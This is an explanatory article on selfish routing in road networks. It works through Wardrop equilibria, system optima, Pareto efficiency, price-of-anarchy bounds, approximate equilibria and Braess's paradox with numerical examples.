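# Selfish road routing: how far equilibrium traffic falls short of efficient traffic, and what a coordinator can do about it

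## How equilibrium, total travel time and Pareto efficiency are defined for road traffic

In selfish routing, each driver takes the quickest route available and ignores the delay this adds for others. Arthur Pigou, a Cambridge economist, described a case with two roads in 1920. In 1924 another economist, Frank Knight, used the term "equilibrium" for the pattern in which no driver can shorten his trip by switching routes. The British traffic researcher John Glen Wardrop stated the idea in 1952 in the form that transport planners still use to forecast traffic on new roads and bridges. Computer scientists later applied the model to data networks, where packets sharing a link can delay one another as cars do on a road.

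Equilibrium traffic can waste time, because a different assignment of the same drivers to the same roads may take fewer hours in total. A lower total does not necessarily mean that every driver is better off, though people often confuse the two.

### Roads, trips and travel times

The model represents a road network as nodes, usually intersections, connected by one-way roads. Planners divide the city into zones and treat each zone as a single point where trips start and end. A large metropolitan area has a few thousand zones, according to the graduate textbook *Transportation Network Analysis, Volume I* (Boyles, Lownes and Unnikrishnan, 2025). *Network Models of Route Choice*, an article from Britain's Institute of Mathematics and its Applications, mentions working models with over a million origin-destination pairs and a billion routes in use.

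For each pair, the modeller fixes a demand, the number of vehicles per hour that want to make the trip. A traffic pattern splits each demand over the available routes, and the flow x on a road is the total traffic on all routes that use it. Each road also has a travel-time function c(x), the time a vehicle needs to cover the road when the flow is x. Roughgarden's Cornell dissertation, *Selfish Routing* (2002), assumes only that this function is continuous, is never negative, and never falls as traffic grows. The time on a route is the sum of the times on its roads.

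Practical work needs a formula, and the standard one carries the name of the Bureau of Public Roads, a former US federal agency:

c(x) = t(1 + 0.15(x/k)^4)

Here t is the time on the empty road and k is its capacity in vehicles per hour. On a road that takes ten minutes when empty, traffic at half of capacity adds about six seconds, traffic at capacity adds a minute and a half, and traffic at twice capacity adds 24 minutes. The formula allows x to exceed k, so "capacity" is roughly the flow at which delay becomes significant, not a physical limit. The values 0.15 and 4 are conventions. *Congestion Reduction in EV Charger Placement Using Traffic Equilibrium Models* (2025) instead fits both values, along with t and k, for each road to travel times from a queueing simulator.

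### Wardrop's two principles

Wardrop's first principle describes how drivers behave. Between any origin and destination, all the routes in use take the same time, and an unused route would take a lone driver longer. Modern definitions also allow the unused route to take equally long. A traffic pattern that satisfies this principle is called a Wardrop equilibrium. Correa and Stier-Moses (2010), in *Wardrop Equilibria*, find the same notion in an 1841 German book on traffic and settlement by J. G. Kohl. Wardrop's second principle describes what an efficient authority would aim for, the lowest average journey time, which is also the lowest total time when the number of drivers is fixed. A pattern that achieves this is called a system optimum.

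A small example shows how equilibrium can differ from the system optimum. Every hour 3,000 drivers travel between two towns connected by two roads. With x drivers per hour on a road, road A takes 10 + x/100 minutes and road B takes 25 + x/200 minutes. In equilibrium 2,000 drivers take A, 1,000 take B, and everybody needs 30 minutes. The system optimum puts 1,500 on each road. A then takes 25 minutes and B takes 32.5, and total travel time falls from 90,000 minutes to 86,250. This split does not last if drivers are free to choose, since anyone on B can save time by switching to A.

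### Many drivers, or a continuum of them

The first principle is similar to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, a state in which no player gains by changing his own choice while the others keep theirs. Only the Nash condition includes the effect of the switching driver's own car on travel time. With a finite number of drivers, someone on A who considers moving to B compares the present time on A with the time on B once B carries one more vehicle. Under Wardrop's condition, he compares the present times on both roads. In the example, the extra car would raise the time on B from 30 minutes to 30.005, an increase of 0.3 seconds. Roughgarden derives Wardrop's condition from the Nash condition by letting the amount of traffic that switches shrink to zero.

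Treating drivers as a continuum makes the mathematics smooth, and Boyles and colleagues compare it to engineers ignoring the atoms in a beam. *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* (Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues, 2020) supports this approximation. It proves that Nash equilibrium flows approach a Wardrop equilibrium as the number of drivers grows, whichever Nash equilibria are chosen, provided that the largest driver's share of the traffic shrinks to zero and total demand converges. Very small games can behave differently. On one network of five roads, two players who each carry half the traffic have one equilibrium in which both take 2 units of time and another in which both take 1.5. With three or more players, the faster equilibrium no longer exists.

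The condition on players' shares matters more than the number of players. *In Congestion Games, Taxes Achieve Optimal Approximation* (2021) points out that adding players does not produce Wardrop's pattern if each player's effect on congestion stays large, and that even if this effect shrinks, convergence may take a great many players. This is not a problem for commuters, but it is for a company that routes thousands of vehicles, because the company bears part of the delay its own vehicles cause. Haurie and Marcotte studied such large players, each controlling all the traffic between one origin and one destination, in *On the Relationship Between Nash-Cournot and Wardrop Equilibria* (1983), and also recovered Wardrop's flows only in the limit.

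Real flows also vary from day to day, while an equilibrium gives only a single number per road. In a second model by Cominetti and colleagues, each potential driver turns up only with a small probability. The flow on a road then stays random, with a Poisson distribution, and the average flows form a Wardrop equilibrium of a slightly modified game, so a Wardrop flow is best read as an average. Counts from a Dublin road on Thursday mornings in 2017 and 2018 follow the Poisson distribution fairly well.

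### What the equilibrium minimises

Nobody in the model tries to minimise anything except his own trip, yet the result solves an optimisation problem. Martin Beckmann, C. B. McGuire and Christopher Winsten showed in 1956 that Wardrop equilibria are the patterns that minimise the sum, over all roads, of

∫₀ˣ c(z) dz

which is the area under the road's travel-time function from zero up to the flow it carries. This sum is the Beckmann potential.

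Moving a small amount of traffic δ from route P to route Q increases the area for each road that gains traffic by about δ times that road's present travel time, and reduces the area for each road that loses traffic in the same way. The potential therefore changes by about δ times the difference between the time on Q and the time on P. At a minimum, no such move can lower the potential, so if P carries any traffic, Q cannot be quicker, as the first principle requires. Conversely, because c never falls as traffic grows, the potential is convex, so any pattern that satisfies the first principle minimizes it.

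An equilibrium always exists because the bowl-shaped function that equilibria minimize always has a lowest point. If every travel-time function strictly rises with traffic, the flow on each road is unique, although different splits of traffic over whole routes can produce the same road flows. If some functions are flat, the flows may differ between equilibria, but the travel times on the roads do not. Every equilibrium therefore has the same total travel time, which can be compared with the optimum.

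The Beckmann potential is an odd quantity, since no driver spends that time. Correa and Stier-Moses mention a model by Farzad, Olver and Vetta that helps to interpret it. If the drivers on each road had an order of priority and were delayed only by those ahead of them, the potential would be the total travel time. On real roads, the whole flow on a road delays every driver on it, and the total travel time is the sum over roads of x·c(x).

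### The delay a driver causes

The system optimum minimises that second sum, and the same argument about moving a little traffic applies to it. The only change is that the derivative of x·c(x) takes the place of c(x):

c(x) + x·c′(x)

At the system optimum, all the routes in use between an origin and a destination have the same total of this expression along their roads, and no unused route has a lower total. The first term is the time that one more driver spends on the road. The second term, x·c′(x), is the external delay, because the extra driver slows each of the x drivers there by c′(x). Roughgarden calls it the "conscientious" term. Drivers at equilibrium ignore this term, which is the only difference between the two conditions.

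| | Equilibrium | System optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers per hour on A and B | 2,000 and 1,000 | 1,500 and 1,500 |
| Minutes per trip on A and B | 30 and 30 | 25 and 32.5 |
| External delay on A and B, minutes | 20 and 5 | 15 and 7.5 |
| Trip plus external delay, minutes | 50 and 35 | 40 and 40 |
| Total travel time, minutes | 90,000 | 86,250 |
| Beckmann potential, minutes | 67,500 | 69,375 |

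At the equilibrium in the table, a driver who switches from A to B saves the other drivers a total of 15 minutes and loses almost no time, but he has no reason to switch. Under the Bureau of Public Roads formula, the external delay, which is the total delay a driver causes others, is always four times his own congestion delay. On the ten-minute road at capacity, congestion delays a driver by a minute and a half, and his presence adds six minutes to the other drivers' total travel time.

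*System Optimum, Price of Anarchy, and Congestion Pricing*, a set of lecture slides from the Indian Institute of Science, finds the system optimum by replacing each c(x) with c(x) + x·c′(x) and solving for the equilibrium. This works because the area under the new function is x·c(x). Tolls use the same substitution. The method requires x·c(x) to be convex. The Bureau of Public Roads function meets this condition, but a road whose travel time jumps suddenly at some level of traffic may not, and equal values across routes then no longer guarantee the lowest total travel time.

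### Lower total time and Pareto improvement

Total travel time doesn't show how that time is divided among drivers. Economists use another standard, named after Vilfredo Pareto, that considers each driver separately. A Pareto improvement makes at least one driver better off and none worse off, and a traffic pattern is Pareto efficient if no Pareto improvement on it is possible. The system optimum is always Pareto efficient, because a change that shortened one driver's trip without lengthening anyone else's would reduce the total, which is already at its minimum. An equilibrium may or may not be Pareto efficient.

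At equilibrium, all drivers with the same origin and destination take the same time. Another traffic pattern is therefore a Pareto improvement over the equilibrium if none of the routes it uses takes longer than that time and at least one is quicker.

The two roads fail this test. At the optimum, the 1,500 drivers on B take 32.5 minutes instead of the 30 they take at equilibrium. Any other split also fails, because the road that gains traffic then takes more than 30 minutes. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto efficient, even though it wastes 3,750 minutes of travel time an hour. At the optimum, drivers on A save five minutes each, twice what those on B lose, so payments or taking turns could in principle leave everyone better off. Either would need a coordinator, which the basic model does not include.

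Roughgarden describes a harsher case, illustrated here with example numbers. One road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the other always takes 1.8 hours. At equilibrium everyone uses the first road and the trip takes an hour. Total travel time is lowest when a tenth of the drivers take the second road, which cuts the trip to 54 minutes for the rest. The total falls by one per cent, but the drivers who switch each spend 48 minutes more. On other networks every driver could save time at once, so a lower total does not show whether some drivers are worse off.

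The price of anarchy is the total travel time at equilibrium divided by the total at the system optimum. For roads A and B, it is 90,000/86,250, or about 1.04. A value of 1 means that no rerouting could reduce the total travel time. The computer scientist Christos Papadimitriou introduced the name in 2001, two years after he and Elias Koutsoupias proposed judging equilibria by their worst case. Following that approach, theorists also use the term for the largest ratio possible in a whole class of networks, which is an upper limit for those networks and not an estimate for a particular city.

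### What the model leaves out

Demand is fixed, so slow roads don't make anyone take the train or stay at home, and clear roads don't attract new drivers. Correa and Stier-Moses describe versions with elastic demand, in which the number of trips depends on how long they take. In those versions, total travel time is not a sensible goal by itself, because keeping people at home would reduce it.

Wardrop's first principle also implicitly assumes that drivers know the travel time on every route, including those they never use, and that they all choose by the same criterion. IMA lists both assumptions among the principle's simplifications. In other models, drivers can misjudge the times, or the times themselves can vary.

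The model is also static, meaning that it describes a steady state, so drivers cannot avoid a queue by leaving earlier. Dynamic models follow congestion as it builds and clears over several hours. Boyles and colleagues consider them more realistic but harder to calibrate, solve and interpret, and say static models remain more common in planning practice. Researchers also agree less on what a dynamic model should contain than on what a static one should.

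A more technical assumption is that the travel time on a road depends only on that road's flow. Cross traffic at a junction violates this assumption. If two roads affect each other equally, a version of the Beckmann potential still exists. If the effects are unequal, there is generally no such potential, and finding the equilibrium requires other methods.

The model does not describe how drivers reach the equilibrium. The usual explanation is that they adjust their routes over many trips until travel times stop changing. In 2010, Correa and Stier-Moses could cite learning rules proven to lead to equilibrium, but only a limited number of experiments on whether people behave as the theory predicts.

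## Pigou's two roads: how large the loss can be

Pigou's example has only two roads, but its loss is the largest possible in any network where each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic. Pigou described the example in words, and the numbers here are the standard modern ones. In Roughgarden's version, commuters drive from a suburb to a railway station by either a short, narrow road or a long, wide one. The narrow road takes x hours when a share x of the drivers use it, and the wide road always takes one hour.

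The narrow road is the quicker one as long as anybody uses the wide one. At equilibrium everyone therefore takes the narrow road, the trip takes an hour, and total travel time is 1. If only a share x takes the narrow road, the total is

x·x + (1 − x)·1

This is lowest at x = 1/2, where it equals 1/4 + 1/2 = 3/4. The price of anarchy is 1 divided by 3/4, or 4/3.

A driver on the narrow road spends x hours on his own trip and imposes an external delay of x hours on other drivers, so he adds 2x hours to total travel time. At equilibrium, x = 1, so he adds two hours, while on the wide road he would add only one. At the optimum, x = 1/2, so a driver adds one hour on either road.

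No driver is worse off at the optimum than at the equilibrium. Half the drivers still take an hour, on the wide road, and the other half now take 30 minutes. The optimum is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, and so is any other split that leaves some drivers on each road. Most of these splits still waste time. With 90 per cent of drivers on the narrow road, for example, the total travel time is 0.91, well above the optimum's 0.75, but the split is already Pareto efficient. Moving more drivers to the wide road would lengthen their trips from 54 minutes to an hour, and moving drivers back would slow everyone on the narrow road.

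### A slower wide road

If the wide road takes 1.2 hours instead, the equilibrium stays the same, with everyone on the narrow road for an hour. The total travel time, x² + 1.2(1 − x), is lowest at x = 0.6, where it equals 0.36 + 0.48 = 0.84, so the price of anarchy is about 1.19. At the optimum, the 60 per cent of drivers on the narrow road save 24 minutes each, and the 40 per cent on the wide road lose 12 minutes each.

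Any rerouting, however small, makes someone worse off, because whoever moves to the wide road travels for 1.2 hours instead of one. The equilibrium is therefore Pareto efficient, although it wastes 16 per cent of total travel time.

| Hours on the wide road | Total at equilibrium | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Total at the optimum | Price of anarchy | Hours lost by each driver on the wide road |
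|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 1.19 | 0.2 |
| 1.8 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 1.01 | 0.8 |

The price of anarchy does not show whether a Pareto improvement exists. When the wide road takes 0.2 hours, the equilibrium wastes only 5 per cent of travel time, yet a coordinator could speed up some drivers without slowing anyone. When it takes 1.2 hours, the waste is three times as large, but no such rerouting exists. In this family of examples, a Pareto improvement exists only if the wide road takes no longer than the equilibrium trip.

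If the wide road takes one hour, a coordinator only has to persuade half the drivers to accept a trip as long as the one they already make. If it takes 1.2 hours, the coordinator has to make some drivers worse off or compensate them. The drivers who gain could in principle compensate those who lose, because the gains total 0.24 hours per unit of traffic and the losses total 0.08.

### The bound of 4/3

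Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that the price of anarchy never exceeds 4/3 if every road has an affine travel-time function, meaning one of the form c(x) = ax + b with a and b not negative. The result covers networks of any size, with any number of origins and destinations. *A geometric approach to the price of anarchy in nonatomic congestion games* (Correa, Schulz and Stier-Moses, 2008) gives a short proof, which takes only a few lines in the affine case.

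Write f for the flow on a road at equilibrium and f* for its flow at the system optimum. Suppose that travel times stay frozen at their equilibrium values, whatever the traffic does. Every driver is already on his quickest route at those times, so no other pattern can have a lower total. Summed over all roads, this says

Σ c(f)·f ≤ Σ c(f)·f*

which is known as the variational inequality. Its left side is the total travel time at equilibrium, C(f). On the right side, c(f) equals (af* + b) + a(f − f*), so

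C(f) ≤ Σ (af* + b)·f* + Σ a·f*(f − f*)

The first sum is the total at the optimum, C(f*). In the second, f* and f − f* are two numbers that add up to f, and their product is largest when they are equal. Hence f*(f − f*) ≤ f²/4. Since af² is at most (af + b)·f, the second sum is at most a quarter of C(f). This leaves

C(f) ≤ C(f*) + C(f)/4

and therefore C(f) ≤ (4/3)·C(f*).

In Pigou's example every step holds with equality. The optimal flow on the narrow road is half the equilibrium flow, and that road takes no time when empty, so b is zero.

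In their original proof, Roughgarden and Tardos halved the equilibrium flow on every road, which in an affine network gives the system optimum for half the demand. The total travel time of this halved flow is at least a quarter of C(f). Each driver who then joins adds at least as much to the total as his trip takes at equilibrium, so adding the other half of the drivers adds at least half of C(f). The total at the optimum for the full demand is therefore at least three quarters of C(f). In Pigou's example, the halved flow contributes 0.25 and the remaining drivers add 0.5.

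The bound is loose when congestion is light, because replacing af² with (af + b)·f adds b·f, where b is the time a road takes when empty. If congestion at most doubles the time on every road, af² is at most half of (af + b)·f, and the bound falls from 4/3 to 8/7, or about 1.14. Correa and colleagues derived stronger bounds of this kind for equilibria whose travel times are not too far above the empty-road times.

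At the other extreme, there is no loss if every road's travel time is proportional to its traffic, c(x) = ax. The external delay on each road is then also ax, so travel time plus external delay is twice the travel time. The route with the shortest travel time therefore also has the lowest sum, and the equilibrium is the optimum. Affine networks lose time only when roads differ in the share of their travel time that is due to congestion.

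### Steeper travel-time functions

Real roads slow down more sharply than a straight line once traffic is heavy. To see what this does, let the narrow road take x^d hours, where d is a whole number, and let the wide road take one hour again. At equilibrium everyone still uses the narrow road and the total is still 1. The optimum puts a share (d + 1)^(−1/d) of drivers on the narrow road, and the price of anarchy becomes

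1/(1 − d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d))

| Power d | Share on the narrow road at the optimum | Total at the optimum | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 1.333 |
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.615 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.630 | 0.528 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.669 | 0.465 | 2.151 |
| 10 | 0.787 | 0.285 | 3.51 |
| 100 | 0.955 | 0.055 | 18.3 |

Roughgarden (2002), in *The Price of Anarchy is Independent of the Network Topology*, proved that these values are also upper limits on the price of anarchy in any network whose travel-time functions are polynomials of degree at most d with no negative coefficients. For large d, the limit grows roughly in proportion to d/ln d.

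The short proof carries over once f*(f^d − f*^d) replaces f*(f − f*). The largest possible value of the new expression is d(d + 1)^(−(d+1)/d) times f^(d+1). The coefficient of f^(d+1) is 0.25 for d = 1 and 0.535 for d = 4, and it equals the time that the optimum saves in the two-road example. Lower powers have smaller coefficients, so the highest power determines the limit.

The Bureau of Public Roads formula is a polynomial of degree four, so the price of anarchy on a network of such roads is at most 2.151. A city would come close to this limit only if nearly all of its travel time were congestion delay. On a road at capacity, congestion accounts for 0.15/1.15, or 13 per cent, of the travel time under the formula. If no road carries more than its capacity at equilibrium, the proof limits the waste to 53.5 per cent of the congestion delay, which is at most 7 per cent of total travel time,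 and the price of anarchy to 1.075. If flows reach twice capacity, the same calculation gives a limit of 1.61.

Without a limit on steepness, the ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to total travel time at the optimum has no upper bound. With d = 100, the optimum keeps 4.5 per cent of drivers off the narrow road, and the rest arrive in about 36 seconds. At equilibrium those drivers use the narrow road too, and everyone's trip takes an hour. As d grows, the total at the optimum approaches zero while the total at equilibrium stays at 1.

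Spare capacity can restore a bound even for functions that rise without limit. Engineers often model the delay on a data link as 1/(u − x), the average time in a queue with random arrivals and capacity u. Roughgarden assumed that the whole network carries at most R units of traffic and that every link has a capacity of at least u, with R below u. The worst possible price of anarchy is then

½(1 + √(u/(u − R)))

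This is 1.21 when R is half of u, 2.08 when it is 90 per cent, and 5.5 when it is 99 per cent.

### Why two parallel roads are enough

Roughgarden showed that the worst-case price of anarchy is no higher in large networks, where drivers with different origins and destinations slow each other down on shared roads, than on two parallel roads with a single origin and destination. His theorem applies to any class of travel-time functions c(x) that includes the constant functions and for which x·c(x) is convex. For such a class, two parallel roads either reach the highest price of anarchy possible on any network or come as close to it as one likes.

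The theorem also shows how to find the worst case. For each function c in the class and each demand r, the first road has travel-time function c and the second has the constant time c(r). All traffic can then use the first road at equilibrium. The highest ratio of total travel time at equilibrium to the optimal total, over every c and r, is the limit for all networks with functions of that class.

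The short proof helps to explain why this works. It compares f with f* one road at a time and uses the network's layout only in the variational inequality, which holds for every layout. So the share of time lost in any network can't exceed what the worst single road allows, and a two-road network can be built around that road.

If a class contains no constant functions but does contain, for every positive number, a function with that travel time on an empty road, the worst case may need many parallel roads. Traffic spread thinly over them barely slows down, so together they act like one road with a nearly constant travel time. If the class has only a few different empty-road times, the worst case may also need roads joined end to end. If every road takes no time when empty, the recipe can fail. For functions of the form ax, it gives 4/3, although the true ratio is always 1.

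Below that limit, layout still matters, so two cities with the same kinds of roads can have quite different prices of anarchy. Layout also affects which Pareto improvements are possible. On parallel roads, any rerouting puts more traffic on at least one road than it has at equilibrium, and drivers on that road cannot gain. On Braess's network, however, rerouting can benefit every driver.

### Comparison with twice the traffic

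Roughgarden and Tardos found another comparison that holds however steeply travel times rise with traffic. If travel-time functions are continuous and never fall as traffic grows, total travel time at equilibrium is no higher than at the system optimum with twice as much traffic between every origin and destination.

The variational inequality gives a quick proof. Let g be the flow on a road in some pattern that carries the doubled traffic. At the frozen equilibrium times, twice as many drivers need at least twice the total, so Σ c(f)·g ≥ 2C(f). On each road,

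c(f)·g ≤ c(g)·g + c(f)·f

because if g is at least f, then c(f) is at most c(g), and if g is smaller than f, then c(f)·g is smaller than c(f)·f. Summing over the roads gives 2C(f) ≤ C(g) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(g).

In the two-road example with d = 100, the equilibrium total for one unit of traffic is 1. The optimum for two units sends the whole second unit down the wide road, for a total of 1.055, so the equilibrium total is only slightly below the theorem's limit. The guarantee is weaker when the optimum carries less extra traffic. The equilibrium total can be up to ten times the optimal total for 10 per cent more traffic.

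Roughgarden also reads the theorem as advice on capacity. For links with the queueing delay 1/(u − x), doubling every capacity makes selfish routing at least as good as optimal routing on the old links. The advice works less well for roads, because doubling the lanes changes the travel time from c(x) to c(x/2) but doesn't shorten the trip on an empty road. The theorem then guarantees only that total travel time under selfish routing is at most twice the old optimum.

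### A few drivers instead of a continuum

All these bounds assume that a single driver has no noticeable effect on travel times. When each driver does have an effect and must keep to one route, the worst case is higher. Christodoulou and Koutsoupias (2005) proved in *The price of anarchy of finite congestion games* that it is 5/2 for affine functions.

Four drivers on a network with three junctions, U, V and W, are enough to reach it. On the roads from U to V, U to W, V to W and W to V, the travel time in minutes equals the number of cars on the road. The roads from V and W back to U take no time. One driver wants to go from U to V, one from U to W, one from V to W and one from W to V. If all four take the direct road, each trip takes one minute and the total is four minutes.

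Suppose instead that each driver goes through the third junction. The roads from U to V and from U to W then carry two cars each, and the roads between V and W carry one car in each direction. The two drivers who start at U take three minutes each and the other two take two minutes each, for a total of ten minutes. No driver can save time by switching routes alone. The driver from U to V, for instance, would be the third car on the direct road and would still take three minutes.

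This pattern is a Nash equilibrium only because his own car would add to the time on the direct road if he switched. Under Wardrop's condition, he would compare his three minutes with the direct road's current two, and switch. The game also has a second equilibrium, in which everyone drives direct and no time is lost. The 5/2 ratio therefore applies to the worst equilibrium, whereas in the continuous model all equilibria have the same total travel time. When there are many commuters and each is a tiny share of the traffic, the relevant limit is 4/3.

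With few drivers, the worst case also depends on the shape of the network. On parallel roads with affine delay functions, the limit is still 4/3, a result Dimitris Fotakis credits to Lücking and colleagues in *Congestion Games with Linearly Independent Paths* (2008). Roughgarden found that the comparison with doubled traffic still holds for a few large players if x·c(x) is convex and players can divide their traffic among several routes. If each player must use a single route, the comparison can fail badly on roads where delay rises without limit as traffic nears capacity.

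### Drivers who accept a slightly slower route

Real drivers do not know travel times exactly, and many will not change a familiar route to save a few seconds. In an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε, no driver's route takes more than 1 + ε times as long as the quickest one available. Older results limit the ratio of total travel time in such an equilibrium to that in the system optimum. For affine functions and tolerances up to 100 per cent, Roughgarden gives a limit of 4(1 + ε)/(3 − ε), which is 1.35 at a tolerance of 1 per cent. *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games* (2008), by Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Paul Spirakis, also covers larger tolerances and finite numbers of drivers.

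Most of the 1.35 is loss that an exact equilibrium can already cause, so these limits do not show how much the tolerance changes total travel time. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, compare approximate equilibria with the exact one. They prove that, for polynomials of degree d and a small tolerance ε, total travel time can rise or fall by a fraction of at most about √(dε), however large the network is. Because of the square root, a small tolerance can have a large effect.

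They illustrate this with copies of Pigou's network joined end to end. With ten copies, each driver chooses between a narrow and a wide road ten times. At equilibrium everyone takes the narrow road each time, and the trip lasts ten hours. If each driver instead takes the wide road in one stage, with a tenth of the drivers doing so at each stage, every narrow road carries 90 per cent of the traffic and takes 0.9 hours. Each trip then lasts 9.1 hours (nine narrow roads at 0.9 hours each, plus one hour on the wide road), while a driver who took only narrow roads would need 9 hours.

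Each driver accepts a route about 1.1 per cent slower than the quickest one, but his trip takes 9 per cent less time than at equilibrium. He takes the slower road in one of the ten stages and benefits from lighter traffic in the other nine. On a single copy of Pigou's network, drivers who accepted the same percentage delay would reduce total travel time by only about 1.1 per cent.

Cheng and Jiang also give exact limits for each tolerance. With affine functions and a tolerance of 1 per cent, the total can be up to 8.6 per cent below the equilibrium total or up to 11 per cent above it. With polynomials of degree four, the range is from 17 per cent below to 24 per cent above. These extremes occur in specially built networks, so they are not forecasts for a city. The upper limits also show that drivers' imprecision can raise the total when no coordinator directs it.

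Layout matters much more here than it does for the price of anarchy. A series-parallel network has one origin and one destination and can be built by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. On such a network, a tolerance of 1 per cent can raise total travel time by at most 1 per cent, a result that Cheng and Jiang credit to Kleer and Schäfer. The same tolerance can lower the total by at most about 1 per cent for each road on the longest route, which is why the chain of ten copies does so well. Most street grids are not series-parallel, and neither is Braess's network. Larger networks of Braess's type reach the square-root limits in both directions. If travel-time functions can be arbitrarily steep, even a tiny tolerance can bring the total on such networks down almost to zero.

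Cheng and Jiang suggest that a navigation app could use drivers' tolerance to reduce total travel time. In the chain of ten copies, the better pattern lasts only as long as drivers pass up the six minutes each could save by staying on the narrow roads. If they all stayed on those roads, the trip would take ten hours again.

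## Braess's four-road network: when every driver could do better

On Pigou's two roads, the optimum shortens the trip for half the drivers and leaves the other half's trips unchanged. In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess described a network on which all the drivers could save time together. They lose this time only because a new road was added, an effect traffic researchers call Braess's paradox.

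In Roughgarden's version, two routes lead from a suburb to a railway station. Each consists of a narrow road that takes x hours and a wide road that takes one hour, as in Pigou's example. The northern route starts with its narrow road and the southern route with its wide road. At equilibrium half the drivers take each route, and everyone needs 1.5 hours.

The road authority then builds a link from the midpoint of the northern route to the midpoint of the southern one, so short and wide that crossing it takes no time. A driver can now use both narrow roads and neither wide one. While the others still split evenly, this trip takes only an hour. More drivers switch to it, and the narrow roads fill up, until everybody crosses the link. Each narrow road then takes an hour, so the trip takes two.

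No other equilibrium exists. If some drivers stay on the northern route, the southern narrow road carries less than the full traffic and takes less than an hour, so those drivers would save time by crossing the link to reach it. The same argument applies to the southern route.

Suppose a share p of the drivers cross the link and the rest split evenly between the old routes. A trip over the link then takes 1 + p hours, and a trip on an old route takes 1.5 + p/2 hours.

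| Share of drivers crossing the link | Minutes over the link | Minutes on an old route | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| 25% | 75 | 97.5 | 91.9 |
| 50% | 90 | 105 | 97.5 |
| 75% | 105 | 112.5 | 106.9 |
| 100% | 120 | 120 | 120 |

While fewer than half the drivers cross the link, those who do are quicker than before it opened, and the rest are slower. Once more than half cross, everyone is slower than before, so the link benefits only those who switch early. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) simulates commuters who adapt at different speeds, on a Braess network with two origins and on a simplified Amsterdam metro. In the simulations, fast learners can take a disproportionate share of the benefit of new routes before the others adapt.

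When a fraction p of drivers use the link, the average trip takes 1.5 + p²/2 hours, so the system optimum leaves the link empty. The price of anarchy is 2/1.5, or 4/3, the same as on Pigou's roads. Drivers could still follow the old pattern, and all of them would prefer it to the equilibrium. Even a partial return would help everyone. If a tenth of the drivers went back to the old routes, their trips would take 117 minutes and trips across the link would take 114, compared with 120 at equilibrium.

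The link lengthens the trip only when traffic is between two thirds of the original level and twice that level. With half as many drivers as originally, the trip takes 60 minutes with the link and 75 without it. At twice the original level, the link makes no difference because the narrow roads are as slow as the wide ones even when nobody uses the link.

### Why no driver can escape alone

At equilibrium, a driver who gives up the link and takes the northern route still shares the northern narrow road with everyone else. He then spends an hour on the wide road instead of an hour on the southern narrow road, so he gains nothing. The other drivers benefit, because the total delay he imposes on them falls from two hours to one.

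This resembles the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both kept silent. Likewise, crossing the link is never slower than taking an old route, whatever the other drivers do. With Roughgarden's numbers, all the routes take equally long when everyone crosses. In a laboratory version with 18 drivers, a driver loses 210 points on a wide road and at most 180 on a narrow one, so crossing always saves at least 30 points.

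Unlike the suspects in the prisoner's dilemma, who only have to keep silent, drivers who avoid the link must also spread over both old routes. If they all took the northern route, the trip would again last two hours. The need to spread out is a minor obstacle, since drivers on the busier route have a reason to switch.

Gisches and Rapoport (2010), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, draw a sharper distinction between Braess's paradox and the prisoner's dilemma. In their view, a single round of the prisoner's dilemma is merely inefficient. It becomes paradoxical when the players know how many rounds they will play and never cooperate because they reason backwards from the last round. Braess's result is surprising without such reasoning, because giving everybody an extra option makes everybody worse off. This also suggests that the authority can remedy the problem by removing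 the option.

### Losses that no road closure can cure

Closing a road does not always help, even where every driver could have a shorter trip. Roughgarden's example is a chain like Cheng and Jiang's, with two copies of Pigou's network instead of ten. At equilibrium, everyone takes both narrow roads, and the trip takes two hours. If half the drivers took the wide road in the first copy and the other half took it in the second, every trip would take 1.5 hours.

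These are the same times as on Braess's network, but here no closure helps. Drivers still make the same two-hour trip if a wide road is closed, and if a narrow road is closed, they must take the wide road beside it, which takes just as long. The better pattern requires each driver to pass up a quicker road on half of the trip.

Milchtaich (2006) gives a similar example in *Network Topology and the Efficiency of Equilibrium*, with weekend visitors to a seaside town. Each visitor loses 2x units of pleasure at the near beach and 2 + x at the longer but more distant one, where x is the share of visitors at that beach that day. Everyone goes to the near beach on both days, and each loses 4 units in total. If half the visitors went to the far beach on Saturday and the other half on Sunday, each would lose 3.5.

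Entry fees that depend only on how crowded a beach is cannot make everyone better off, but a rule against visiting the near beach on both days can, and it lowers the cost to 3.5. On a road network, this rule would be a turning restriction, which leaves every road open but forbids one combination of them.

### Which road layouts allow these losses

Milchtaich also determined which road layouts allow such losses for at least some travel-time functions when all drivers share one origin and one destination. He treats every road as two-way and, where necessary, uses the travel-time functions to make one direction prohibitively slow.

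Under his definition, Braess's paradox occurs when slowing roads down makes equilibrium trips quicker. Closing a road is the extreme case. He proved that a layout allows the paradox if and only if it is not series-parallel, meaning that it cannot be built entirely by joining roads end to end and side by side. Equivalently, a layout allows the paradox if and only if two routes could use the same road in opposite directions, as they could on Braess's link. Every such layout contains Braess's network, in the sense that one can build the layout from that network by adding roads, placing new junctions on existing roads and lengthening the trip at either end.

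The proof compares the equilibria before and after a closure. If the layout is series-parallel and demand is unchanged, some route has traffic on every road after the closure, and at least as much as before. This route took at least the equilibrium time before the closure, and it cannot have become quicker, because its roads are at least as busy. Since all its roads carry traffic, it takes exactly the new equilibrium time, which is therefore no shorter than the old one. Braess's network has no such route, because closing the link halves the traffic on both narrow roads, and each remaining route includes one of them.

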